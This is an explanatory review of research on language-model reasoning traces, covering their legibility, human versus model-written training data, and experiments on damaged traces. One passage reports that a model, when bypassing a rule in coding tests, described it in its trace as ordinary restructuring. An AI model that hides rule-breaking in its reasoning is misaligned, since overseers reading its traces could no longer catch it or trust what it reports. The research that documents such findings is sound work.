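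The most extreme case came from a card puzzle that the model practised during RL. Near the end of training, it started the puzzle in ordinary language, but most of its long attempts gradually turned into strings of card symbols, arrows and invented terms, joined by hyphens and dotted with skull emojis. Some of it can be decoded. "K♣→t2" apparently moves the king of clubs to the second column, and a skull seems to mark a dead end, so the text looks more like a private notation than nonsense. The model typically returned to normal prose shortly before using a tool or replying to a person, so RL had not destroyed its ability to write clearly.

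Anthropic also had another Claude model score transcripts from about 2,900 test sessions for "illegible thinking", meaning text that is unlike human writing and hard to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly worse than all three earlier models in the comparison. In one session, nearly a year and a half after the release of R1, it put the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports less illegible thinking than in Mythos 5, though slightly more than in Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

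OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a problem with short traces instead. OpenAI gave a second model the traces and asked it questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. The second model answered correctly less often from Astra's traces than from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra's traces were shorter, some of them empty or nearly so, and left out evidence that the second model needed. The gap narrowed with longer traces.

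Astra's wording was also less clear in some coding tests. When it bypassed a rule, it tended to describe this as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing the rule. A short trace can therefore be quick to read but still leave out everything the reader wanted to know.

Outsiders can't check these reports against the traces. Roytburg and colleagues left the leading closed models out of their study because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Anyone who distils such a model has to train on those summaries, and an experiment on R1's traces suggests that summaries are easier to read but make worse training data.

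### A test with human readers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained student models on four kinds of trace and then asked people to rate the same four kinds. The questions came from CoTemp QA, a set of problems about events that overlap in time. Each problem gives a few facts about a person, and answering it requires one or two of them. In an invented example of the same form, Maria Holm played for Lund from 2003 to 2008 and for Malmö from 2008 to 2012, and she captained the national team from 2005 to 2007. The question is which club she played for while she was captain.

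The first set of training traces came straight from R1 and covered only questions that R1 had answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned these into a second set of summaries under 100 words and a third set of explanations written after the fact. A program produced the fourth set by picking out the relevant facts, which guaranteed that each trace was correct. For Maria Holm, the trace would include only the fact that the captaincy fell within her years at Lund.

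Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on 3,798 questions and tested them on 950 others. Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. For all four models, training on the program's correct traces gave lower accuracy than training on the summaries or explanations.

The reader study had 100 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in research. Each group of 25 saw one kind of trace, and every group had the same five questions. After each question, participants rated statements about the reasoning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated how demanding and frustrating the task had been.

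| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

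R1's traces ranked last in every row. Their ratings for understanding were still above the midpoint of 3, so the typical reader could more or less follow them with a lot of effort. Oddly, readers also saw more gaps in the longest traces, perhaps because they couldn't find the steps among the digressions.

The order of the ratings is more reliable than the exact figures. The paper calls the ratings medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings is a whole number, so these are presumably averages. The significance tests are also hard to reconcile with the table. R1's traces differ significantly from the program's on every measure, yet on mental demand the difference between 4.65 for R1's traces and 2.87 for the summaries is not quite significant (p = 0.055).

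Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users. Their results support this for the traces they tested, but they don't show that a trace must be hard to read to teach well. R1's traces differed from the others in length, content and style. A summary of under 100 words leaves out most of the working, and a student trained on summaries also writes less before it answers, so it has fewer steps in which to compute. The program's traces are even shorter and plainer. Any of these differences could explain why the students trained on the other traces did worse. To isolate style, someone would have to rewrite R1's traces in clear prose, keep their length and content, and train another student on the result.

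The task was also easy, chosen so that ordinary people could understand it. A page of deliberation is bound to seem tiresome when the question takes only one comparison of dates. A mathematician reading a hard proof might be glad to see the abandoned attempts and might find a two-line template useless. The study included no expert readers, mathematics or code. It also capped training examples at 1,024 tokens, about a sixth of the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics traces, so it provides little evidence about what student models learn from much longer traces.

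### Readability measured without readers

Having people rate thousands of traces is too slow and expensive, so Roytburg and colleagues built automatic measures and applied them to 84,396 traces from 12 open models. The traces covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

Three of the measures are simple. Length is the number of tokens or sentences. Redundancy is the share of sentences that another network represents as having nearly the same meaning as an earlier sentence. For backtracking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marks the steps where the trace reverses or changes strategy.

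A trace that consisted only of "The answer is 5" would get top marks on these measures. To test whether a trace shows enough of its working, the researchers gave the first part of it to a weak model and had that model finish the problem. They used Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, two small models with no special training in reasoning. Let a(x) be the share of problems the weak model gets right after seeing the first x% of the trace. The main score, which they call first-order transfer utility, is the average of a(x) over x = 2, 4, 6, ..., 100.

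Suppose a weak model is given one teacher's traces up to each of five successive cut-off points, and its accuracy at those points is 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average is 60%. If another teacher's traces leave its accuracy at 20% until the last part gives the answer away, the average is only 36%. A trace therefore scores well if its first half is already useful to a reader.

A further score measures how evenly the help arrives. If h(x) is the share of traces for which the weak model first succeeds at point x, then

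evenness = − Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50

where 50 is the number of cut-off points. The score is 0 if the weak model always first succeeds at the same point and 1 if its first successes are spread equally over all 50.

The table gives the ranks of six of the 12 models, with 1 as the best. Models rank higher for shorter traces and for less redundancy and backtracking.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking | Help to weak models | Evenness |
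|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek's 32B Qwen student | 68 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

No model did well on everything. Gemma's traces averaged 686 tokens and OpenReasoning's 5,716, and longer traces generally helped weak models more (a correlation of 0.68). Roytburg and colleagues tested whether this was only because long traces state the answer early and then keep verifying it. The ranking stayed much the same when they used only the text before the answer first appeared.

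They also conclude that the most accurate models write the traces that help weak models least, but the evidence for this is thinner. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the helpfulness of its traces is only −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which tie for third in accuracy, rank first and third in helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fits the claim, since its compact traces seem to skip steps that a small model can't fill in.

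SFT on R1's traces brought a student model within two points of R1's accuracy, but R1 ranks third for helping weak models and the student ranks tenth. The student's traces are shorter than R1's and backtrack more. It seems to have learned to backtrack without learning to show its work as fully, though this is only one pair, and ranks can exaggerate small differences.

The researchers planted errors in traces and asked a weak model to judge whether each answer was right. In mathematics, the answers it called wrong were more often actually wrong when the teacher had a high help score (a correlation of 0.90). In graduate science, this link disappeared once they controlled for length, probably because a weak model can recheck a line of algebra but can't work out a missing fact about chemistry.

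They also tested three reward models, which are networks that score responses. Two of these had learned to score from comparisons between pairs of responses. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to how much a trace helped weak models. A developer who adds such a reward to RL might therefore not get traces that others can follow.

None of this involved human readers, who may well disagree with the measures. R1's traces ranked near the top for helping weak models but came last with the participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study. The tasks were different, but the conflict makes sense. Restating a result may give a small model another chance to use it, but it makes the trace more tedious for a person to read.

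### Traces rewritten as attempts and outcomes

If making traces more readable reduces accuracy, a student trained on tidier traces should do worse. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried this with a million mathematics traces in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*. A program cut each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm" and labelled each piece as an attempt. A Llama model with 70 billion weights then added the outcome of each attempt, written as a sentence or two or a short equation. Dana's trace would become an attempt with b = 4, with the outcome "b = 4 gives 58 pens, which is too many", followed by an attempt with algebra, with the outcome "b = 3".

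The average trace had about seven attempts of 690 tokens each. The rewriting added an outcome of about 100 tokens after each attempt and removed nothing, so the traces became 15% longer. Readers can skim a rewritten trace by reading about 760 tokens of outcomes instead of 5,050 tokens of working.

Sarwar and colleagues fine-tuned two models that could already reason, once on the raw traces and once on the rewritten ones, and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. The rewritten traces raised Llama-Nemotron-8B's average score from 71.0% to 73.6% and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's from 63.6% to 68.7%.

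Nearly all of the Qwen gain comes from the two smallest tests, AIME 2024, where the model solved 16 problems instead of 10, and AMC 2023, where it solved 35 instead of 30. On the other five tests, the average rose by only 0.7 points for Qwen, compared with 2.0 points for Llama-Nemotron. We can safely conclude only that the added structure did no harm.

Longer traces give a model more steps to compute in, which alone might explain a gain. The researchers therefore trained another copy of Llama-Nemotron on traces in which a meaningless symbol replaced every token of the outcomes. They also tested a version that was trained further with finished attempts hidden and that deletes each attempt from its context as soon as it has written the outcome.

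| Llama-Nemotron-8B, by training and use | Average of seven tests (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| Attempts with outcomes | 73.6 | 63.3 |
| Attempts with blank outcomes | 72.2 | 56.7 |
| Attempts with outcomes, attempts deleted during use | 67.2 | 46.7 |

With blank outcomes, 1.2 points of the 2.6-point gain remained. The content of the outcomes may therefore account for about half of the improvement, although differences this small could easily change in another run.

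Deleting the attempts cut the text the model had to keep by about 85%, but the model solved 14 AIME problems instead of 19. Sarwar and colleagues attribute the drop to cuts in the middle of a step and to summaries that missed the point. Both faults would also mislead a person who read only the outcomes, though the researchers did not test the format on people. The experiment shows that signposts do not reduce accuracy. It does not show whether the working could be in clearer prose, because the attempts kept their original wording.

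## Solutions written by people against traces written by a model

If people find a model's traces hard to read, they could write the training data themselves. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compared one student model trained on detailed human solutions to 50 problems with another trained on a reasoning model's traces for the same problems. The student trained on the human solutions learned far less, even after three rounds of revisions to those solutions.

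### Fifty problems and four versions

The problems came from an online forum for competition mathematics and ranged from AIME level to that of the US national olympiad. One asks for all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². The writers were former competitors who had become students, professors and engineers. They produced four versions:

1. The writers recorded their thinking in great detail. Du and colleagues told them not to imitate models such as R1.
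2. They divided each solution into marked phases, such as a restatement of the problem, a straightforward approach, "But wait..." at an obstacle, and another approach.
3. They added special cases and simplified versions of the problem, a technique they knew from teaching.
4. They put the steps in the order in which a solver might discover them. A person writing up a proof may announce that a triangle is equilateral and then justify it, whereas a model's trace finds one pair of equal angles, then another, and only then draws the conclusion.

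The model-written traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It wrote 512 solutions to each problem, and Du and colleagues picked one that had the right answer and was roughly 3,000 tokens long. The student was Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that Hu and colleagues had trained on 920 traces. Training ran for 50 steps, each of which covered every solution once.

The test had 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME and HMMT, with 64 attempts at each. In the last column of the table, a problem counts as solved if the right answer is the most common one among the 64 attempts.

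| Training data | Examples | Average tokens | pass@1 (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.51 | 15.23 |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.04 | 13.28 |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.88 | 10.94 |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.47 | 13.28 |
| QwQ traces | 20 | 3,400–3,800 | 17.10 | 27.73 |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.29 | 33.59 |
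| None (Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct) | – | – | 11.72 | 16.14 |

The last row shows a much larger mathematics model that does not write long traces. The student trained on 20 QwQ traces clearly beat it, and the students trained on human solutions scored less than half as much in a single attempt.

Both sets used the same 50 problems, so the choice of problems can't explain this. Length can't explain it either, because in a separate run, QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any of the human versions, still brought the student to 19.67%. The revisions did not help. The first human version, produced before the writers tried to make their solutions more like a model's, scored highest, but the differences among the four versions are too small to rank them with any confidence.

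By majority vote, the student trained on version 1 comes close to the 72B model. It could therefore reach a fair number of right answers, but most of its attempts were wrong, and the wrong answers were scattered. It is less clear whether training on the human solutions made the student worse. The closest available baseline is 5.38%, which the untrained 32B model scored with 20 QwQ traces in its prompt. By that measure, the human solutions barely changed the student's performance.

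### Phrases added and phrases removed

Du and colleagues also looked for a cheaper source of reflective text. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of the same base model that follows instructions but does not write long traces, to solve the 50 problems while thinking aloud. The prompt called for doubts, false starts and checks, and suggested phrases such as "Hmm, let me see". This produced 2,499 usable solutions, or 4,953 when the prompt also included 20 of QwQ's traces as examples. Students trained on the two sets scored 12.26% and 11.49%, about the same as the 72B model.

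Next, the researchers had the Instruct model edit the larger set. In one prompt, they asked it to insert at least three to five moments of self-checking, and in another they added QwQ's traces as templates. In a third, they supplied a wrong solution and asked the model to work some of its mistakes into the correct solution and then fix them. The scores were 12.08%, 12.36% and 11.10%, so none of the edits made a real difference.

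The edits probably failed because the editor started from a finished solution. In Dana's problem, it might add "Wait, let me double check" after 4b = 12 and then confirm the line. The student model is trained on the phrase, but nothing that follows depends on the check. Even when the editor plants a mistake, it already knows the correction, so the text need not show how a solver would notice the mistake.

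Deleting the ten most frequent phrases of this kind from the 50 QwQ traces made just as little difference. The student scored 18.70%, compared with 19.29% when trained on the full text. In a ByteDance study, *The Molecular Structure of Thought*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) removed or replaced such words in a different set of QwQ traces. Words like "wait" sped up learning, but with enough training the students did about as well without them.

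This shows that a student can learn without seeing such words, which the word ban on the 920-trace student left open. It must learn from the rest of the trace, presumably from the way one attempt replaces another.

### How little the student needed

Twenty traces come to about 70,000 tokens, compared with 4.3 billion in DeepSeek's training set. A text that short can't teach much mathematics, and its subject matter seems to make little difference, since 50 traces covering only 10 of the problems gave 21.19%. This suggests, more strongly than the 920 traces did, that a small set mostly brings out what the base model can already do. Putting the same 20 traces in the model's prompt, without training on them, did not have this effect.

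Smaller models responded differently when Du and colleagues trained them on the same traces. Qwen2.5-7B stayed below the 72B model's score, and Qwen2.5-14B only slightly exceeded it. That is a demanding comparison for a model a tenth of the size, and it does not show whether the small models improved on their own scores from before training. DeepSeek's 7B student learned a great deal from long traces, but it trained on about 800,000 samples. Twenty traces may be enough only when the base model can already almost do the work.

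All these results come from 50 problems and one training recipe, and the large effect appeared in only one base model. The recipe is the most serious limitation, because the researchers chose it by testing settings on the 50 QwQ traces. Those traces gave only 6.52% with a learning rate ten times higher and 8.53% with one ten times lower. Neither score is far above those from the human solutions. The human solutions might have done better with settings tuned for them, although their scores would have had to more than triple to match the QwQ traces under the chosen recipe.

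### Ordinary solutions to easier problems

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, made a similar comparison with much more data and much shorter solutions. They used three datasets that include human solutions: MATH (school competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and MBPP (small Python programming tasks). Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote 64 solutions to each problem. From these, the researchers randomly drew one with a right final answer and one with a wrong final answer, where such solutions existed. For MATH this gave 5,809 solutions with right answers and 6,076 with wrong ones, against 7,500 human solutions. They cut all three GSM8K sets to 594 solutions each, because Gemma seldom got those problems wrong, and all three MBPP sets to 354 each.

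They also had the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions, keeping the same logical steps. The table gives each student's best test score during training, in percent.

| Test and student | Human | Model, right answers | Model, wrong answers | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 22 | 23 | – |
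| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 52 | 53 | – |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 38 | 40 | – |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 58 | 59 | – |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 70 | 69 | – |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 47 | 45 | 46 |

Training on model-written solutions beat training on human-written ones in most comparisons, even when every model-written solution had a wrong final answer. Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy on MATH over five training runs was 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with model solutions that reached wrong answers and 22.3% with model solutions that reached right ones. This result is reliable, because runs on the same training data differed by less than a point.

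Qwen2.5-1.5B is the main exception, though it followed the general pattern on MBPP. It did slightly better with human solutions on MATH, and the source made no difference on GSM8K. It already scored 53% on MATH and 69% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so it had little left to gain. Llama's result on MATH is also weaker than the table suggests, because the table reports best scores, which overstate performance when scores fluctuate during training. Averaged over all of training, Llama scored 15% with the wrong-answer solutions and 17% with the human ones.

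In a fourth task, Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human solutions to compare, but it shows that correctness matters when the teacher stays the same. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% when fine-tuned on solutions with correct answers and 16% on solutions with wrong answers.

A model can learn from solutions with wrong answers because many of their steps are sound. In one MATH problem, a student has to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. One solution divided the problem into the correct cases but miscounted two of them, giving 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 instead of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Another counted the same three combinations three times and reached the right answer by luck. Chandra and colleagues checked ten wrong-answer and ten right-answer solutions from the 27B model. In this small sample, six of the wrong-answer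 solutions had only minor faults, and four of the right-answer solutions contained faulty reasoning.

### Why the human solutions teach less

One explanation is that people write up a solution after they have found it, so the text leads the reader to the answer by a good route and leaves out the search. Version 4 of the Nvidia solutions was an attempt to fix this, but it scored 4.47%, hardly different from version 3. This suggests that the order of the steps is not the cause, but it is a weak test of the broader idea, because the writers reconstructed the order of discovery from solutions they already had, and the data contained no wrong solutions.

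Chen and colleagues also found that training on human solutions did not give the gains of training on R1's traces. They then measured how much information each step added in logical deduction problems. Human reasoning mostly advanced at an even pace, which changed by less than 0.1 on their scale in 81.3% of cases. The pace of R1's reasoning changed by more than 0.1 in 76.1% of cases and picked up towards the end. One would expect a written explanation to progress evenly. The measurement shows that the two kinds of text differ, but not that this difference is why training on R1's traces works better.

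Another explanation is that human text is less familiar to the student. Before training, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 per token on the human MATH solutions and 0.57 on solutions from the 27B model that reached the right answer. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.57. Since SFT makes the largest updates on improbable tokens, more of the training on a human solution goes into matching the writer's choice of words, which may have nothing to do with the mathematics.

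Familiar text helps only if enough of the reasoning in it is sound. Chandra and colleagues had the 27B model write solutions full of invented formulas and false reasoning. The starting loss on these was 0.59, nearly as low as on the same model's good solutions, yet training on them left Gemma-2-2B at 8%. Gemma-2-2B's own wrong-answer solutions should be more familiar to it than anyone else's, but training on them brought it to only 15%, below the 17% from human solutions.

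The paraphrase test is meant to separate the two by keeping the human reasoning but changing the wording. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20%, halfway to its score with model solutions that reach the right answer. But the paraphrases were only slightly more familiar to the model than the original text. Perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss per token) fell from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop of about 2% in the loss. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole gain. In the example that *Shape of Thought* prints, the paraphrase also ends with a set sentence announcing the final answer. The test prompt asks for that sentence, and the human solution lacks it, so some of the improvement may come from a more consistent format.

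Du and colleagues offer a related explanation, that several people wrote the solutions in different styles and 50 examples were too few to average out the differences. If so, having a single model edit the solutions should help. Editing raised Version 4 from 4.47% to 7.82% with one prompt and to 10.03% with another, even though the second prompt cut the text to less than half its length. The improvement could come from more consistent style or more familiar wording. Having one person write all 50 solutions would help to tell these apart.

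With the edited human solutions, the student approached but did not reach the roughly 12% it scored with thousands of the Instruct model's own solutions. Those solutions should be about as familiar to Qwen2.5-32B as any text could be, since the Instruct model was built from it, but they still produced a much lower score than the 19% from 50 QwQ traces. Unfamiliar or inconsistent wording may therefore explain why human solutions did worse than ordinary model-written ones, but it does not explain the gap between 12% and 19%. That gap most likely arises because QwQ's traces record a real search, which neither the human writers nor the editing model supplied.

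The base model may also have been trained on model-written reasoning already, so that a few traces were enough to make it reason that way again. Developers do train on such text before fine-tuning. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model, describes collecting over 250 million mathematical problems to build a body of thinking traces for a late stage of pretraining. This isn't evidence about Qwen2.5, which is more than a year older and came out before QwQ-32B-Preview. Qwen2.5 may well have been trained on many ordinary worked solutions, since the 1.5B version scored 53% on MATH without fine-tuning, while Llama-3.1-8B, with five times as many weights, scored 13%. It is unknown whether its training data included anything like a long trace.

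Meta released Llama-3.1-8B before the first models that wrote long traces, so it is a partial test of whether a model must see such traces in pretraining to learn from them. When Chen and colleagues trained the base version on 20,000 of R1's traces, its score on MATH-500 rose from 3.2% to 30.6%, while its score on AIME 2024, which has harder problems, stayed near zero. So a model can learn from long traces without having seen them in pretraining, but this one needed a thousand times as many examples as Qwen2.5-32B. Its much smaller size could explain its weaker results as well as its pretraining could.

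### Human ideas in a model's words

Human reasoning can still be useful as training material. Gemma-2-9B got its best score on MATH, 37%, from the paraphrased solutions, which kept the human steps but put them in a model's words. It scored 34% when trained on the 27B model's own solutions that reached the right answer.

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, used harder problems, 417 old AIME questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all of 32 attempts, with human solutions from a public wiki. Ordinary SFT on these solutions made the model worse, which they attribute to skipped steps. When an expert writes only that the quadratic formula gives a certain value, a human reader can fill in the working, but a model that learns to write this way skips calculations it needs.

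The researchers therefore put the human solution in the model's prompt and had the model write out the full reasoning as if it were solving the problem for the first time. The rewritten solutions were on average four times as long as the originals. The researchers then trained the model on them without showing it the human solutions. They also changed the loss to penalise the model for resembling a copy of itself that had been given only a list of intermediate results, because that copy tended to jump from one result to the next.

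With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 63.3% of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, up from 51.7% before training. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the share rose from 41.0% to 46.0%. The model's pass@1 hardly changed on BeyondAIME and fell from 9.8% to 8.8% on AIME. The training widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve without making it more reliable, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found for RL.

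In a control, the model got only the final answer and had to invent a justification, and training on those justifications lowered its scores. The gain therefore depended on the ideas in the human solutions as well as on the familiar wording. It also depended on the student model, since the same method did not improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics.

A student model can therefore learn a person's mathematical ideas if a model spells them out first. But a finished solution contains little of the search that led to it, and people asked to add the search afterwards did not do so in a form that Qwen2.5-32B could use. The Nvidia result is evidence about solutions people write for readers, which may be quite different from how they think while solving a problem.

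Psychologists record people's thinking by asking them to speak aloud as they work. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) analyses nearly 5,000 such recordings of people playing the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, and turns each one into a map of the player's search. Training a student model on similar transcripts for harder problems would test whether it can learn from people how to search, and whether the dead ends in human thinking are as useful to it as those in QwQ's traces.

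## Training on traces with errors and missing steps

Qwen2.5-32B learned very little from correct solutions written by people, while smaller models learned from solutions with wrong answers. Correctness therefore can't be the main thing a model gets from a trace. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what a model needs, by damaging good traces in one respect and training on the result. They concluded that the structure of a trace matters and its content hardly does.

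### What each kind of damage does

Li and colleagues started with 4,618 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview solved a mathematics problem correctly. They made a separate copy of the set for each kind of damage and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each copy with the same settings. For the set with wrong final answers, they instead used an equal number of QwQ's failed attempts.

Each response has a long section of thinking followed by a written-up solution. The researchers used a Llama model with 70 billion weights to split the thinking into steps at each backtrack, self-check or other break. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems, and left the written-up solution unchanged. Dana's trace would have three steps: the attempt with b = 4, the algebra and the check.

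| Damage | Effect on Dana's trace |
|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | The algebra ends "so 4b = 8 and b = 2", and the answer is 2 |
| 70% of digits randomised | "6(2 − b) + 18b = 92 + 4b, and that has to be 31, so 7b = 15 and b = 8" |
| All digits randomised | "3(9 − b) + 72b = 16 + 0b, and that has to be 85, so 2b = 47 and b = 6" |
| "Wait"-type words removed | The algebra begins "I can solve this directly" |
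| Steps shuffled | The trace opens with "Wait, I can solve this directly" and ends with "Try b = 4: 40 + 18 = 58. Too many" |
| Steps deleted | Only the written-up solution remains |
| Foreign steps inserted | In place of the algebra: "Wait, the triangle is isosceles, so the other base angle is 40°" |

The next table gives the student's scores in percent. AMC 2023 is a school competition with 40 problems, and OlympiadBench is a larger set of olympiad problems. In the last three rows, the damage affects every step.

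| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All "wait"-type words removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
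| Steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| Foreign steps inserted | 77.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

The paper lists an average of 56.7 for the untrained student, but the student's four scores average 54.2, the figure the paper uses elsewhere. Measured against 54.2, the student was slightly better after training on the shuffled traces, whereas 56.7 would make it look slightly worse.

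Students trained on traces with wrong answers, or on traces with "wait" removed, achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from correct traces. The student trained on traces whose digits were mostly random achieved a little under two thirds. The "wait" result agrees with the two experiments in the previous section that deleted such words. Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain, and inserting foreign steps left the student well below its starting score.

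The students trained on damaged steps still sounded like reasoning models. After full shuffling, more than 92% of the student's answers opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Its AIME answers averaged about 18,000 tokens, against 13,000 after training on correct traces. The student trained on foreign steps would announce a "Case 2" without a Case 1. The loss rewards the student for matching its training traces. If most steps begin with a change of direction, most shuffled traces do too, so the student learns to open that way.

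### Training a small part of the weights

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the student has to change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has 5,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 5,000 columns. W holds 25 million numbers. With r = 64, the setting for QwQ's traces, B and A together hold 640,000, or 2.6% as many.

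LoRA updated fewer than 5% of the student's parameters and did about as well as full fine-tuning. With 7,000 of QwQ's traces, the LoRA student averaged 63.6% on five tests of mathematics and programming, compared with 62.7% for the fully fine-tuned student. With 17,000 traces, the averages were 64.4% and 61.1%, but the LoRA student's lead came entirely from AMC 2023, where it solved 36 problems and the other student solved 28.

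Earlier studies had found LoRA weak at teaching new facts, so the researchers took its success as a sign that the traces mainly teach a way of working. This interpretation fits the evidence from 20 and 920 traces. But LoRA's success is not strong evidence by itself, because 5% of 32 billion weights is 1.6 billion numbers, enough to store a lot of new mathematics.

### Structure and content

Many of the differences between kinds of damage are too small to interpret. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems, as it would after a single run. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap between correct and wrong final answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models 20 times each and found standard deviations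 of 5 to 15 points from the random seed alone, with the largest variation on AIME and AMC. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

The Berkeley results show signs of noise. Removing a fifth of the "wait"-type words gave an average of 62.3%, lower than the 63.0% from removing all of them. The student models trained on 7,000 and 17,000 undamaged QwQ responses, some of them to programming problems, averaged about 64% and 62% on the same four mathematics tests. So the 66.3% for correct traces may have been high by chance, and the mild damage may not have lowered accuracy at all.

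The harm from shuffling is easier to believe because it also appears on the larger tests. On MATH-500, the student solved 37 fewer problems after training on shuffled traces than after training on correct ones, and 18 fewer after training on traces with 70% of the digits randomised.

But the contrast between structure and content also depends on the amount of damage. When the researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced only a third of the steps, the averages were 62.3%, 62.3% and 63.7%, no worse than the 62.0% when they randomised 70% of the digits. Random digits and misplaced steps have no common scale, and either kind of damage can look harmless depending on the amounts chosen.

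The clearest counterexample is the loss of all digits from the traces. Every step was still in place, including the "wait" and the equals sign, but the student could no longer solve any problems. No damage to the structure reduced performance nearly as much.

Shuffling doesn't test structure alone either. In Dana's trace, the check "24 + 30 = 54" depends on b = 3, which comes from the algebra, and the algebra depends on the definition of b. If shuffling puts the check before the algebra, the student has to predict "24 + 30" before b = 3 has been derived. Each step keeps its own content but no longer follows from the content before it, so shuffling does harm partly by damaging content.

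Deleting every step is a different test because it amounts to training on short solutions. Li and colleagues ran a similar test, using short solutions that a public dataset gave for the same problems, and the student's average fell to 43.8%. Those solutions may not have been very good. The one printed in the paper derives two contradictory conditions, drops one of them and gives 100 as the answer, when the correct answer is 901.

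The student's prior ability also matters. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.8% on MATH-500 before it saw any of these traces, so it did not need them to learn arithmetic such as 40 + 18 = 58. Correct arithmetic in the traces may be essential only for a student that can't already do it.

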